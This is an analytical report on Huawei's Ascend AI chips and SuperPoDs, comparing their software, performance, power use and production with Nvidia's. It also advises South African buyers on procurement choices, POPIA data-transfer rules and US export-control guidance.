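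Nvidia also restricts its software, CUDA. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei is making its Ascend AI GPU software toolkit open-source* describes CUDA as closed and notes that in 2024 Nvidia banned translation layers, programs that let CUDA software run on other chips. CANN gives developers more access to the code than CUDA does, but a company that switches between them still depends on a single chip maker.

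### What PyPTO can do so far

PyPTO is Huawei's attempt to make programming Ascend easier. Programmers write in Python, and the framework translates their code in several steps into instructions for the chip. They can write operations on whole tables of numbers and leave the details to PyPTO, or control the smaller blocks within those tables, called tiles, when they need more speed.

Liao also wants engineers to be able to program whole SuperPoDs and clusters with PyPTO, so that a single program could describe the work of a million processors. Engineers could then move work shared by a group of chips from one board to a whole SuperPoD by changing where the program runs, without rewriting it.

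The software Huawei has released is newer and more modest. The project's page, PyPTO (2026), dates the launch to December 2025 and the first numbered version to January 2026. A version from 30 March added support for training on clusters. Version 0.2.0 followed on 10 April and changed how programmers write their code, so early users may have had to revise their programs.

A separate PyPTO collection provides sample kernels for models from DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Google's Gemma family. These are useful to a team that needs to write its own kernels, but they don't show one program controlling a SuperPoD. The collection requires CANN 9.1.0, while vLLM Ascend's July version required 9.0.1 on the main Ascend chips, so a team that wanted both would have needed two installations.

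### "No forced migration"

George promised in Sandton, in Gibson's paraphrase, that customers could grow "with no forced migration to proprietary systems". This is literally true, because a company can keep its Nvidia servers, add an Atlas server beside them and let its applications use both through the same web interface. Yu's judge used the interface OpenAI made popular, which many applications already support.

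But moving a job to the Atlas server means moving to a largely proprietary system, because the chips, CANN and the drivers all come from Huawei. A customer could later move open models and standard PyTorch code back to Nvidia or to another supplier with moderate effort. It couldn't do the same with kernels written in Ascend C, and would lose the money spent on them.

Some customers can leave the porting to software companies. Gibson reports that Huawei's partners include more than 2,000 of them, with more than 6,700 products. The article doesn't say how many run on the Ascend 950 or are available in South Africa, so a customer would need to ask about the product it wants.

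Software that supports many kinds of chip also makes it easier to switch chips. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute, used its FlagOS system to adapt V4-Flash to more than eight chip designs, according to the Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break from Nvidia* (2026). A company that used such a system would depend less on vLLM Ascend, but would still need Huawei's drivers.

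### What to try before committing

A team can find out most of what it needs to know with one borrowed or rented server. Several of these tests follow Yu's recommendations:

1. List every CUDA kernel in the existing software, including those inside libraries. If there are none, the move may be fairly simple.
2. Use the chip and software versions that the supplier will deliver. A trial on an Ascend 910 says little about faults on the 950.
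3. Run the exact model, number format and input types planned for daily use. Yu's image model needed changes that the standard text setup didn't.
4. Send the same few thousand requests to the Ascend server and to a trusted system, and compare the answers. If they differ, compare the results layer by layer to find the error.
5. Run the server at its expected peak load for at least two weeks. Record every restart, wrong or empty answer and rise in memory use.
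6. Increase the number of requests until total output stops growing, and plan capacity from that point rather than from the data sheet.
7. Install one software update during the trial, repeat the comparison and try returning to the old version.
8. Record the engineers' hours throughout. If the trial takes 400 hours and the team expects four updates a year at 60 hours each, the first year costs 640 hours, to set against any saving on the hardware.

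## How does Huawei compare with Nvidia in performance and output?

Nvidia's chips are several times as fast as Huawei's, and Nvidia sells about four times as many. Huawei connects more chips in one machine, but the largest Atlas 950 listed on Huawei's product page still calculates more slowly than a single rack of Nvidia's newest processors.

### Chip against chip

In *Huawei's roadmap to 2031*, Epoch AI measures both companies' chips in H100 equivalents, dividing each chip's FP8 speed by the 1,979 teraflops of Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 910C lacks FP8, so Epoch AI compares 16-bit speeds instead. An Ascend 950 with 1 petaflops counts as half an H100, and the slower version in the Atlas 950 cabinet counts as 46% of one. The H100 began shipping in 2022, which puts Huawei about four years behind.

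Huawei's own figures also imply that its chips are individually slower than Nvidia's. CGTN (2025) reports that Xu expected the Atlas 950 SuperCluster to have 2.5 times the scale of Colossus, the supercomputer built by Elon Musk's xAI, and 1.3 times its computing power. Each Ascend chip would then be 52% as fast as a chip in Colossus, which at the time ran mainly on Nvidia H100s and closely related chips. TechRadar's *Huawei throws massive 1-million NPU gauntlet at Nvidia and AMD* notes that xAI was already working on a larger successor.

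The table compares the new Ascend chips with Nvidia's current ones. Nvidia's FP8 speeds are rack totals divided by 72. The Rubin total is derived from a comparison Huawei published in 2025.

| | Ascend 950DT | Ascend 960DT (early 2027) | Nvidia B300 | Nvidia Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed in FP8 | 1 petaflops | 2 petaflops | 5 petaflops | about 17 petaflops |
| Speed in FP4 | 2 petaflops | 4 petaflops | 13.5 petaflops | 35 petaflops |
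| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 9.6 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 22 TB/s |
| Link bandwidth, both directions | 2 TB/s | 2.2 TB/s | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s |

Huawei's 950DT has a fifth of the speed of Nvidia's B300 in FP8 and less than a sixth in FP4, but half its memory bandwidth. The gap should therefore be smallest in decode, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and DeepSeek's measurements are consistent with this.

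Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's 950DT costs about $20,000 and Nvidia's B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 would provide 3.4 times as much FP4 computing per dollar as the 950DT, 2.5 times as much FP8 computing, and the same memory bandwidth. The Huawei price is a guess, so these ratios are rough.

Epoch AI expected Nvidia's FP4 performance to reach 17.5 times Huawei's in 2027, which matches Rubin's 35 petaflops against the Ascend 950's 2. Huawei has since moved up the release of its next chips. The 960DT would cut the gap to about 9 times in early 2027, and the 8-petaflop 960PR to 4.4 times later that year. Huawei had planned to reach 8 petaflops only in late 2028, with the Ascend 970. But the 960PR has 2.4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, compared with 14.4 planned for the 970, so its extra computing speed will mostly help prefill.

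### Why the chips are slower

US export controls keep the most advanced machines for printing circuits out of China. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's processors, fits 113 million transistors into each square millimetre. Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Rubin. SMIC's next process should increase its density by only about 20%, so Huawei must get most of its planned improvement from putting more or larger pieces of silicon into each package.

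Larger pieces of silicon are more likely to contain a defect. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 square millimetres work, but at the same defect rate only 12% of pieces measuring 800 square millimetres would. By the same formula, 18% of 910C-sized pieces (665 square millimetres) would work, and 35% of 950-sized pieces (400 square millimetres). SMIC's actual defect rate may be different, but the higher share of working pieces is probably why Huawei chose a smaller size for the 950. The smaller size also helps explain why the 950 is slower than the 910C in 8-bit arithmetic.

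Huawei's long-term answer is LogicFolding, which stacks layers of circuits. Huawei is trying it on phone chips first and plans to use it in an Ascend chip in 2030. A stack works only if both its layers work. In the same example, about half the stacks of phone chips would work, but only 1 or 2% of the stacks of 800-square-millimetre pieces would. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to stack its own circuits from 2028, using a denser process.

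### One SuperPoD against one Nvidia rack

At the 2025 launch, Huawei called its SuperPoDs the most powerful in the world and said they would remain so "for years to come". It compared the Atlas 950 with Nvidia's NVL144. Convequity's *Huawei Ascend AI Chip Roadmap & System level performance data*, an investor newsletter, lists the Atlas 950 as having 56.8 times as many chips as the NVL144, 6.7 times the computing power, 15 times the memory and 62 times the link bandwidth.

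Nvidia now calls the NVL144 the Vera Rubin NVL72. The old name counted dies, and each processor has two. Huawei used that count for Nvidia but counted whole packages in its own machine, which understated its lead. By package count, the Atlas 950 has 114 times as many processors. Huawei's memory ratio implies that Nvidia's rack has 77 terabytes, more than a terabyte per processor. Huawei therefore apparently included the slower memory of Nvidia's CPUs but counted only HBM in its own machine, which understated its lead in memory too.

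A bigger problem is that these ratios describe a machine with 8,192 chips, while the product page stops at 1,024.

| Machine | Processors | FP8 | FP4 | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 950, as announced | 8,192 | 8 exaflops | 16 exaflops | 32.8 PB/s |
| Atlas 950, largest on the product page | 1,024 | 0.94 exaflops | 1.83 exaflops | 4.1 PB/s |
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | 0.36 exaflops | 0.97 exaflops | 0.6 PB/s |
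| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 | 1.2 exaflops | 2.5 exaflops | 1.6 PB/s |
| Ascend 960 SuperPoD, planned for late 2027 | 4,096 | 8 exaflops | 16 exaflops | 39.3 PB/s |
| Nvidia NVL576, expected in 2028 | 576 | – | about 22 exaflops | about 18 PB/s |

Sixteen Huawei cabinets have about three quarters of the arithmetic speed of one Vera Rubin rack. They have 2.6 times its memory bandwidth, so they could generate answers faster when memory bandwidth is the limit. Seven Vera Rubin racks together match the Atlas 950's announced FP8 speed, with 504 processors to coordinate instead of 8,192.

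Huawei's lead in the size of one machine may not last for years either. The row for Nvidia's NVL576 uses Epoch AI's middle estimate of 38 petaflops per Rubin Ultra processor. At that speed, the NVL576 would overtake the Ascend 960 SuperPoD, which Huawei markets in English as the Atlas 960E, according to newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026). The original Atlas 960, with 15,488 chips, would have stayed well ahead.

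The two companies' figures for link bandwidth may also not be directly comparable. Inside an Nvidia rack, all 72 processors can send data to any of the others at full speed at the same time. Huawei's total adds up what each chip can send into the network, and Epoch AI warns that traffic between distant chips may be congested. Huawei says the Atlas 950 connects 8,192 NPUs "without convergence", meaning that the network doesn't narrow along the way.

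Both may be partly right. A chip can use only about half its bandwidth for traffic to other cabinets, so bandwidth drops at the edge of the cabinet. If one tier of switches connects all the cabinets, as in Huawei's Hot Chips example, it need not drop any further. Huawei could settle the question by publishing the data rate between two halves of the machine, but Epoch AI found no such figure.

Most of the speed gain Huawei projects for the Atlas 950 comes from using more chips. Convequity gives the machine's projected training speed as 4.91 million tokens per second, 17 times that of the 384-chip machine. The Atlas 950 has 21 times as many chips, so each new chip would train at about 80% of the old chip's speed. In inference with FP4, each would be about 24% faster than the old chip.

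### Google's pods

Google also joins thousands of its own AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), into pods. A pod of the Ironwood generation contains 9,216 TPUs and, according to Google, reaches 42.5 exaflops in FP8, more than five times the speed announced for the Atlas 950. Google announced the pod in April 2025, five months before Huawei claimed to have the most powerful SuperPoD, so Huawei's claim holds only if Google is excluded.

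Google and Huawei connect their chips differently. Google arranges its chips in a three-dimensional grid whose opposite edges join up, and optical switches connect cubes of 64 chips. Each chip has direct links only to its neighbours, so in a grid of 9,216 chips (16 by 24 by 24), data takes 32 steps to travel between the most distant pair. Traffic between Huawei's cabinets probably passes through a single tier of switches, so its paths are shorter. Google's design makes very large machines cheaper to connect, but engineers have to place each part of a job carefully, which is also true to a lesser degree of Huawei's design.

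### Power and floor space

In 2025, SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei's CloudMatrix384 drew 3.9 times as much power as Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. But the Huawei machine was faster, so it needed about 2.4 times as much power for the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. Both companies now sell newer machines, and Huawei's disadvantage has grown.

The table uses an assumed power draw of about 140 kilowatts for an Nvidia rack of either generation, roughly what server makers list for the GB300. The GB200 and GB300 have about the same speed in FP8.

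| | Power | Kilowatts per petaflops, 8-bit | Kilowatts per petaflops, FP4 | Kilowatts per TB/s of memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix384 | about 550 kW | 0.95 | – | 0.44 |
| Atlas 950 cabinet | about 100 kW | 1.7 | 0.88 | 0.39 |
| GB300 NVL72 | about 140 kW | 0.39 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

The Atlas 950 needs 4.4 times as much power as the GB300 for the same FP8 performance and about 6 times as much for the same FP4 performance, but only 1.6 times as much for the same memory bandwidth. The real gap is somewhat wider, because the Nvidia rack includes its main switches and Huawei's figure leaves out the communication cabinets. Epoch AI also cites Nvidia's claim that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB300. The task isn't specified, so the claim can't be added to the table.

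For a buyer with access to enough electricity, chip prices matter more than the power bill. Huawei's cabinets would use about 15 gigawatt-hours a year per exaflops in FP8, and Nvidia's about 3.4. At 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity would cost a little over $1.1 million a year. At Epoch AI's assumed prices, the chips for one exaflops would cost about $22 million from Huawei and $8 million from Nvidia.

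The full Atlas 950 takes up 125 square metres per exaflops. If each Nvidia rack had as much room as a Huawei cabinet, the GB300 would take up about 17 square metres per exaflops and Vera Rubin about 5, not counting extra network racks.

### What Huawei can make in a year

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million of its own. It bases Huawei's total on how much memory Huawei can get from each source and which chips that memory fits. In the table, each Ascend 950 counts as 0.51 H100s and each 910C as 0.76.

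| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of the memory | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Cheaper memory, probably Chinese | 379,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 326,000 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM | 121,000 |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 866,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is slightly higher, at the equivalent of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's total is 23 million, so Huawei produces 3.8% as much computing power, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch AI's range. If all the 950PRs have 28 cores, like those on the Atlas 350, and all the 950DTs have 32, Huawei's total falls to about 780,000, or 3.4% of Nvidia's.

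The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which argues for keeping export controls, reaches a similar result with assumptions more generous to Huawei. It assumes that Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, but still estimates that Huawei would produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls even as Huawei's production doubles because Nvidia's chips are improving faster.

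These figures measure theoretical speed. Epoch AI thinks the gap is wider in practice because Nvidia's software makes fuller use of its chips. However, Huawei's share of memory bandwidth should rise faster over the next two years than its share of computing power.

### The shortage of fast memory

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck in September 2025. The United States had restricted HBM exports to China in December 2024. Before the rules took effect, Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of these and lost a fifth of its share in production. The rest would be enough for just over a million 910Cs. Huawei had used most of this supply by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

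The 950PR avoids the shortage. Huawei describes its memory as a cheaper type of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to LPDDR, the memory in phones and laptops. That would explain both its low bandwidth and why Huawei could start mass production early in 2026.

Huawei depends mainly on the Chinese memory maker CXMT for the 950DT's memory. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will devote 30,000 silicon wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the output in 2026 and 65% in 2028, and that a chip is finished five months after production of its memory starts.

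Epoch AI treats the forecasts as year-end rates and adds the five-month delay. Without these two assumptions, its estimate of how many 950DTs Huawei could make with Chinese memory in 2026 would be about 960,000 instead of 240,000. Even then, Huawei's total output would be only just over 5% of Nvidia's. The estimate of smuggled memory is much weaker because it relies on unusual jumps in two distributors' revenue, but smuggled memory accounts for a small part of the total.

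Epoch AI also calculates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone, leaving out the 950PR and all foreign memory. In that case, Huawei's output would be about 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Combined advantage | nearly 200 times | about 100 times |

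By 2028, slow chips would limit Huawei almost as much as scarce memory. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as it could buy in China that year, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would still reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario, Huawei's output in 2030 would be 12 to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2028.

The accelerated roadmap doesn't change this gap much. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, a summary published a week after Huawei's new schedule, Somala and Bye (2026) still put Nvidia's output at roughly 25 times Huawei's. The earlier launch can't affect output in 2026, and it may not raise output in 2027 either. A 960DT has three times as much HBM as the smaller 950DT but calculates only twice as fast. The HBM in 240,000 of those 950DTs, which together provide 240 exaflops in FP8, would be enough for only 80,000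 960DTs, which would provide 160 exaflops. Huawei could avoid this loss by making a version of the 960DT with less memory.

### Demand in China

Huawei can sell every chip it makes. Xu expects the world's supply of AI chips to catch up with demand around 2029, and perhaps later in China (梁卡尔, 2026, *华为发布Peerium计算架构与灵衢总线，昇腾芯片中国市场占有率超英伟达*). According to Caijing, Wang said in his September keynote that AI models in China process about 500 trillion tokens a day and will process about 2,000 times as many by 2030.

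If all 500 trillion daily tokens were answers from a model like DeepSeek-R1, at 2,400 tokens per second per chip, China would need 2.4 million Ascend 910Cs running around the clock. Epoch AI's estimates for 2025 and 2026 total 2.3 million Ascend chips. Many of the tokens are probably cached prompts or come from smaller models, so the real need is lower. But companies also need spare chips for busy hours, and developers need others for training.

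Large training clusters take up much of the supply. Huawei says it is deploying and testing an installation with 256,000 cards. Liao told journalists that its size suits both the models that Chinese laboratories want to train and the power available at a single site. If it uses the chips listed on the Atlas 950's product page, its peak FP8 performance is 235 exaflops, equal to that of about 47,000 Nvidia B300s. Its 4,000 computing cabinets would draw 400 megawatts, compared with about 91 megawatts for the racks housing the B300s.

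This one installation would need 256,000 950DTs, or 80% of the 320,000 that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek reportedly plans to use 160,000 Huawei chips. If those are also 950DTs and the two projects don't overlap, together they would need 416,000, which is more than Huawei's expected output for the year. If six laboratories each wanted 200,000, filling their orders would take nearly four years at the 2026 rate.

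Some of this demand comes from Chinese companies that can't buy the chips they would prefer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep training on Western chips when they can get them. DeepSeek tried to train an earlier model, R2, on Ascend chips but went back to Nvidia when it couldn't complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site.

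US policy on selling AI chips to China keeps changing. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications to sell Nvidia's H200 there case by case instead of presuming refusal. The change didn't cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so it is roughly twice as fast as an Ascend 950. According to 母, Xu said China can't depend on a seller who offers a chip one day and refuses the next.

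Xu also told journalists that Ascend has overtaken Nvidia in China, though he said data on Nvidia's share are hard to collect. The claim is plausible, but it is weak evidence of which chips customers would choose in an open market. In 2024, Nvidia sold an estimated one million H20s, a less powerful chip made for China, according to a Bloomberg report republished by IEEE ComSoc.

Huawei has delivered more than 1,000 SuperPoDs built with the 910C. Together they contain at least 384,000 chips, with about as much computing power as 290,000 H100s. At the rate Epoch AI estimates for 2026, Nvidia produces that much computing power in less than five days.

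### Can joining chips make up for export controls?

Joining more chips in each machine doesn't give Huawei more chips overall. The 320,000 950DTs expected in 2026 would make 39 machines with 8,192 chips each or 312 with 1,024 each, and the combined peak speed would be the same either way.

Faster links can still make each chip more useful. Yang said that UnifiedBus raises a 100,000-chip cluster's training speed from 20% to 35% of its peak (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*), which would make training 1.75 times as fast. Wang said that communication takes more than 40% of the time in clusters of ordinary servers. His figure is consistent with Yang's, since eliminating communication that takes 43% of the time would also make training 1.75 times as fast.

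Wang also cited a Huawei simulation in which SuperPoDs of about 4,000 chips raised that share 2.75 times compared with eight-chip servers. If shorter communication alone explained this gain, communication would have to take at least 64% of the time in the ordinary cluster. No published measurement supports either gain. In the largest measured run, which used 384 older chips, the share reached 19% with a mixture-of-experts model.

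If every Ascend chip became 1.75 times as useful and Nvidia's chips didn't improve, Huawei's output in 2026 would rise from 3.8% of Nvidia's to 6.7%. The increase would be equivalent to 660,000 additional H100s, a large gain for Chinese developers. The true gain must be smaller, because half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which are meant mainly for prefill, and prefill hardly benefits from faster links.

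The strategy works better for a single training run, where the size of the largest machine matters more than the national total. Training a model that uses 2 trillion parameters per token on 40 trillion tokens would take 480 trillion trillion operations, at six operations per parameter for each token. The 256,000-card installation would need 118 days at 20% of its peak speed and 68 days at 35%. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a very large model despite the controls, if the machine ran reliably for that long. The chip shortage would be a bigger problem afterwards, when millions of people wanted to use the model and other laboratories wanted the same chips.

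Cooter (2026), in *Huawei aims to deliver faster AI chips, faster*, suggests that Huawei has another motive for using clusters, since a cluster might be powerful enough for customers while its individual chips attract little attention from regulators. Huawei's limited manufacturing is a simpler explanation, and it also fits Huawei's roadmap for doubling the speed of its chips as soon as it can.

### Xu's answer to calls for a slowdown

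At the September press session, a journalist asked Xu about recent calls by leading US developers to slow down AI. According to Huawei's summary, Xu replied that people in China may feel the risks less strongly because American developers have more computing power and may have got further. He said Chinese developers need to speed up until they can feel the risks too, and may then agree with the Americans. He added that developers have to balance progress against risk, and that AI must serve good purposes.

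Xu's reply assumes that developers will notice a danger in time to respond, but a laboratory that waits until it can feel the risk may already have built the dangerous model. Chinese developers also publish many of their models, and nobody can recall a model once others have downloaded it. A warning from a more advanced laboratory is useful because it can arrive earlier. Xu also has a commercial interest in faster development because it increases demand for chips, although Huawei can't meet existing demand.

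## What would a buyer outside China face?

About six weeks before George's talk in Sandton, Xu told international journalists that Huawei had no plans for a full expansion abroad, because it couldn't make enough chips even for China. According to Huawei's summary, he added that demand was very strong in several countries, where Huawei was testing and supplying small quantities. The summary doesn't name them.

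George's announcement is compatible with this, because Huawei can start selling in a new market with very few machines. One Atlas 950 cabinet with 64 chips would take 0.02% of the 320,000 Ascend 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Ten cabinets would take 0.2%, which Huawei can spare. But a South African order competes with orders from Chinese laboratories that want tens of thousands of chips each, and Xu's answer suggests that Huawei supplies those laboratories first.

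Xu expected large-scale supply of the 950DT SuperPoDs only around the turn of the year, so Huawei is unlikely to have these machines in quantity anywhere much before George's launch date. A company that orders an Atlas 950 at the South African launch should plan for delivery well into 2027, unless Huawei commits to an earlier date. The Atlas 350 card may arrive sooner because its chip, the 950PR, went on sale first, though Xu said its supply was also small.

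The air-cooled Atlas 850E may also be delivered early. Li reports that customers can expand one system to 96 chips, or twelve servers, which is less than a tenth of the 1,024 chips given at the Barcelona launch. A buyer who expects to need more than twelve servers should ask which limit applies.

### Plans and rumours abroad

Malaysia first announced a plan to use Ascend chips on 19 May 2025, when its deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, said the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's AI systems by 2026. Her office withdrew the remarks the next day without giving a reason. The week before the announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned about using Ascend chips.

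Interest has since revived. On 12 June, Patrick (2026) reported that Huawei was considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, according to its cloud chief. In July, Li reported market rumours that a South Korean cloud provider had secured 2,000 Ascend 950 chips, enough for 31 cabinets, and that similar deals were progressing in Russia and Malaysia. No official source had confirmed the rumours. In September, The Straits Times (2026) mentioned Malaysia and Egypt as markets that Huawei was exploring. In November, TransMedia (2026) listed Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Colombia for new data centres with the 950DT.

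None of this is evidence that an Atlas 950 is running outside China. A South African customer should ask Huawei to name an organisation outside China that already runs one, and then call that organisation.

### Buying, renting or sending requests

A company in Johannesburg can use Ascend chips without owning them, either by renting them from Huawei's cloud business or by sending requests to a model that someone else runs on them in China.

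| | Buying hardware | Renting from Huawei Cloud | Sending requests to Shantou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available | After the South African launch | Since 30 November 2026 | Since 13 November 2026 |
| Where data is processed | In the buyer's own building or a local data centre | Not announced | In China |
| Who controls the machine | The buyer | Huawei | A Chinese operating company |
| Who chooses the model | The buyer | Usually the customer | The operator |
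| Main cost | The machine, power and staff | Rent for the time used | A charge for the tokens used |

**Buying** gives the most control. The owner controls access and can disconnect the machine from the internet, so prompts and answers need never leave the building. Huawei still provides the drivers, updates and repairs, so the contract should state whether its engineers may connect remotely and what they can see. The owner also pays for idle time. A company whose server is busy two hours a day has bought twelve times the capacity it uses.

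Renting computing power from Huawei Cloud avoids the wait for delivery. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reports that the service opened to foreign customers on schedule, two months after its launch in China. It runs on clusters of 1,024 chips, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026). Renting also helps Huawei manage its chip shortage, since many customers can share chips without Huawei having to ship them. IT Reseller's *Huawei soll seine KI-Cluster nun weltweit vermieten* (2026) attributes the demand to geopolitics and to customers who want a second source of computing power.

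Huawei says the service can keep a training job going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. At the failure rate reported for systems of about 1,000 chips, one every 300 hours, a 40-day job would have about three hardware failures. Recovery would take up to about half an hour in total, plus the time to repeat any work since the last save. No customer has published results confirming Huawei's claims.

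TechNode doesn't report where the servers are. Huawei Cloud has had data centres in Johannesburg since 2019, but a customer can't assume that the new chips are there. The location determines which country's authorities can demand access to the data, so the contract should specify it. Huawei operates the machines wherever they are, so a customer has to trust its staff and security.

**Sending requests to China** takes the least work. In the coastal city of Shantou, three companies started a cluster of 950DT chips for foreign users on 13 November 2026. IT之家's *全国首个昇腾 950DT 词元出海算力集群在汕头启用* (2026) reports that China Telecom provides the building and the network, Huawei the computers, and Guangdong Tianyima, a local technology company, pays for the project and runs it as a business. The cluster is at a landing station for undersea cables. A request arrives by cable, the chips generate the answer,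 and only the answer travels back.

The local authorities call this "token export". Alwihda Info's *Shantou Drives AI Token Export Boom* (2026), a reprint from the Chinese newspaper People's Daily, presents it as a way to turn electricity into a more valuable export. 董 gives an example from 18 May, before the new cluster existed, when a user in Singapore asked an AI toy for a fairy tale. The spoken request went to Shantou, and software there responded within a tenth of a second.

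Johannesburg is about 11,000 kilometres from Shantou, roughly four times as far as Singapore is. A signal takes at least 110 milliseconds to get there and back, and longer in practice because real cables take longer routes. This delay hardly matters for a chat or a document summary, because it comes once, before the first word, but it rules out the earphones and glasses George described.

The project cost 1 billion yuan, about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). At Epoch AI's guess of $20,000 per chip, that would buy fewer than 7,500 chips, since the money also has to cover buildings, cables and switches. IT之家 reports that the city's foreign traffic grew from about 100 million tokens a day in April to 100 billion half a year later. Most of that growth must have come from other machines, since the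 new cluster had only just opened. Foreign customers have registered demand for more than 3 trillion tokens a day, 30 times as much, but IT之家 notes that registered demand isn't actual use.

The operators advertise that computing power goes abroad while "data does not leave the country", meaning China. A South African customer's prompt does leave South Africa. Encryption protects the prompt in transit, but the chips can't process it until it is decrypted, so encryption doesn't protect it from whoever controls the servers.

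The city also subsidises the business with vouchers for computing and tokens, so prices may be low. But a customer who only wants a cheap open model can get one from many providers, running on either Nvidia's or Huawei's chips, and some of those providers may be closer to home.

### Personal information under South African law

South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act (POPIA) covers information about living people and companies. Under section 72, an organisation may send this information to a recipient abroad only if one of several conditions applies. The main conditions are that a law or binding agreement gives the information protection similar to POPIA's, that the person has consented, and that a contract with the person requires the transfer.

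A South African medical insurer might want a model to summarise its members' claims. If it runs the model on its own server, POPIA's rules on foreign transfers don't apply, though it must still keep the data secure. The transfer rules do apply if Huawei engineers abroad can read server logs that contain parts of the claims. If the insurer uses Huawei Cloud, whether the rules apply depends on where the servers are and who can access them.

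With Shantou, the insurer would certainly be sending the claims abroad. China has had its own personal information law since 2021, but the insurer would have to show that the law protects South Africans well enough, or sign an agreement that adds the missing protection. An agreement would bind the operator, but it couldn't prevent the Chinese state from demanding data under Chinese law. To send health information or information about children to a country without adequate protection, an organisation generally needs prior authorisation from South Africa's Information Regulator.

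An organisation that hires another to process personal information also needs a written contract that requires proper security. The hiring organisation remains responsible to the people concerned, and the regulator can impose fines of up to 10 million rand. The simplest precaution is to send nothing personal. A retailer could use Shantou to translate product descriptions, which contain no personal information, or could remove names and account numbers from customer letters before sending them. It would also have to remove any other identifying details, because a letter can identify its writer without a name.

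### How the US guidance works

On 13 May 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces export controls, published a warning about advanced Chinese chips. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. It rests on an argument with several steps:

1. US export rules can apply to a chip made abroad if its makers used certain American software, technology or manufacturing equipment. BIS considers this likely for all advanced chips designed by Chinese companies.
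2. The designer then needs a US licence to send the design files to the factory, and the factory needs one to deliver the finished chips. Deals involving certain blacklisted companies need one too.
3. Without these licences, somebody probably broke the rules while making the chip.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, finance, store, transport, use or service an item while knowing of such a violation.
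5. Being aware of a high probability counts as knowing. BIS has now told the whole industry that the probability is high, so a buyer can hardly plead ignorance.

In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Lichtenbaum (2025), who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, traces this method to the war in Ukraine. BIS published a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent violation of its rules, which put anyone who serviced them at risk of penalties. Before that, it had mostly applied the prohibition to companies that reported their own illegal exports.

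Whether a Huawei chip is prohibited depends on how it was made. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. issues worldwide crackdown on using Huawei Ascend chips* notes that the original Ascend 910 isn't on the list. Huawei bought those chips legally from TSMC in 2019 and 2020.

The department first announced that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, and The Decoder reported the guidance in those terms. Soon after publication, the department replaced that sentence with a warning about the risks of using the chips. The guidance itself also refers to risk. The new wording is less absolute, but the legal argument and possible penalties are the same.

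### Does it cover the Ascend 950?

BIS doesn't name the Ascend 950, which Huawei announced four months after the guidance. But BIS calls its list illustrative and applies the same presumption to any Chinese chip that meets the technical limits in entry 3A090 of the US control list. The main limit, which dates from October 2023, is a "total processing performance" of 4,800. This is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number:

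1,000 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 8,000

Even the slowest version of the Ascend 950, at 804 teraflops, reaches about 6,400, so the chip is almost certainly covered, along with the boards and servers that contain it. Huawei could rebut the presumption by showing that it had the licences, or that nobody used controlled American technology to make the chip. A customer cannot verify the second claim.

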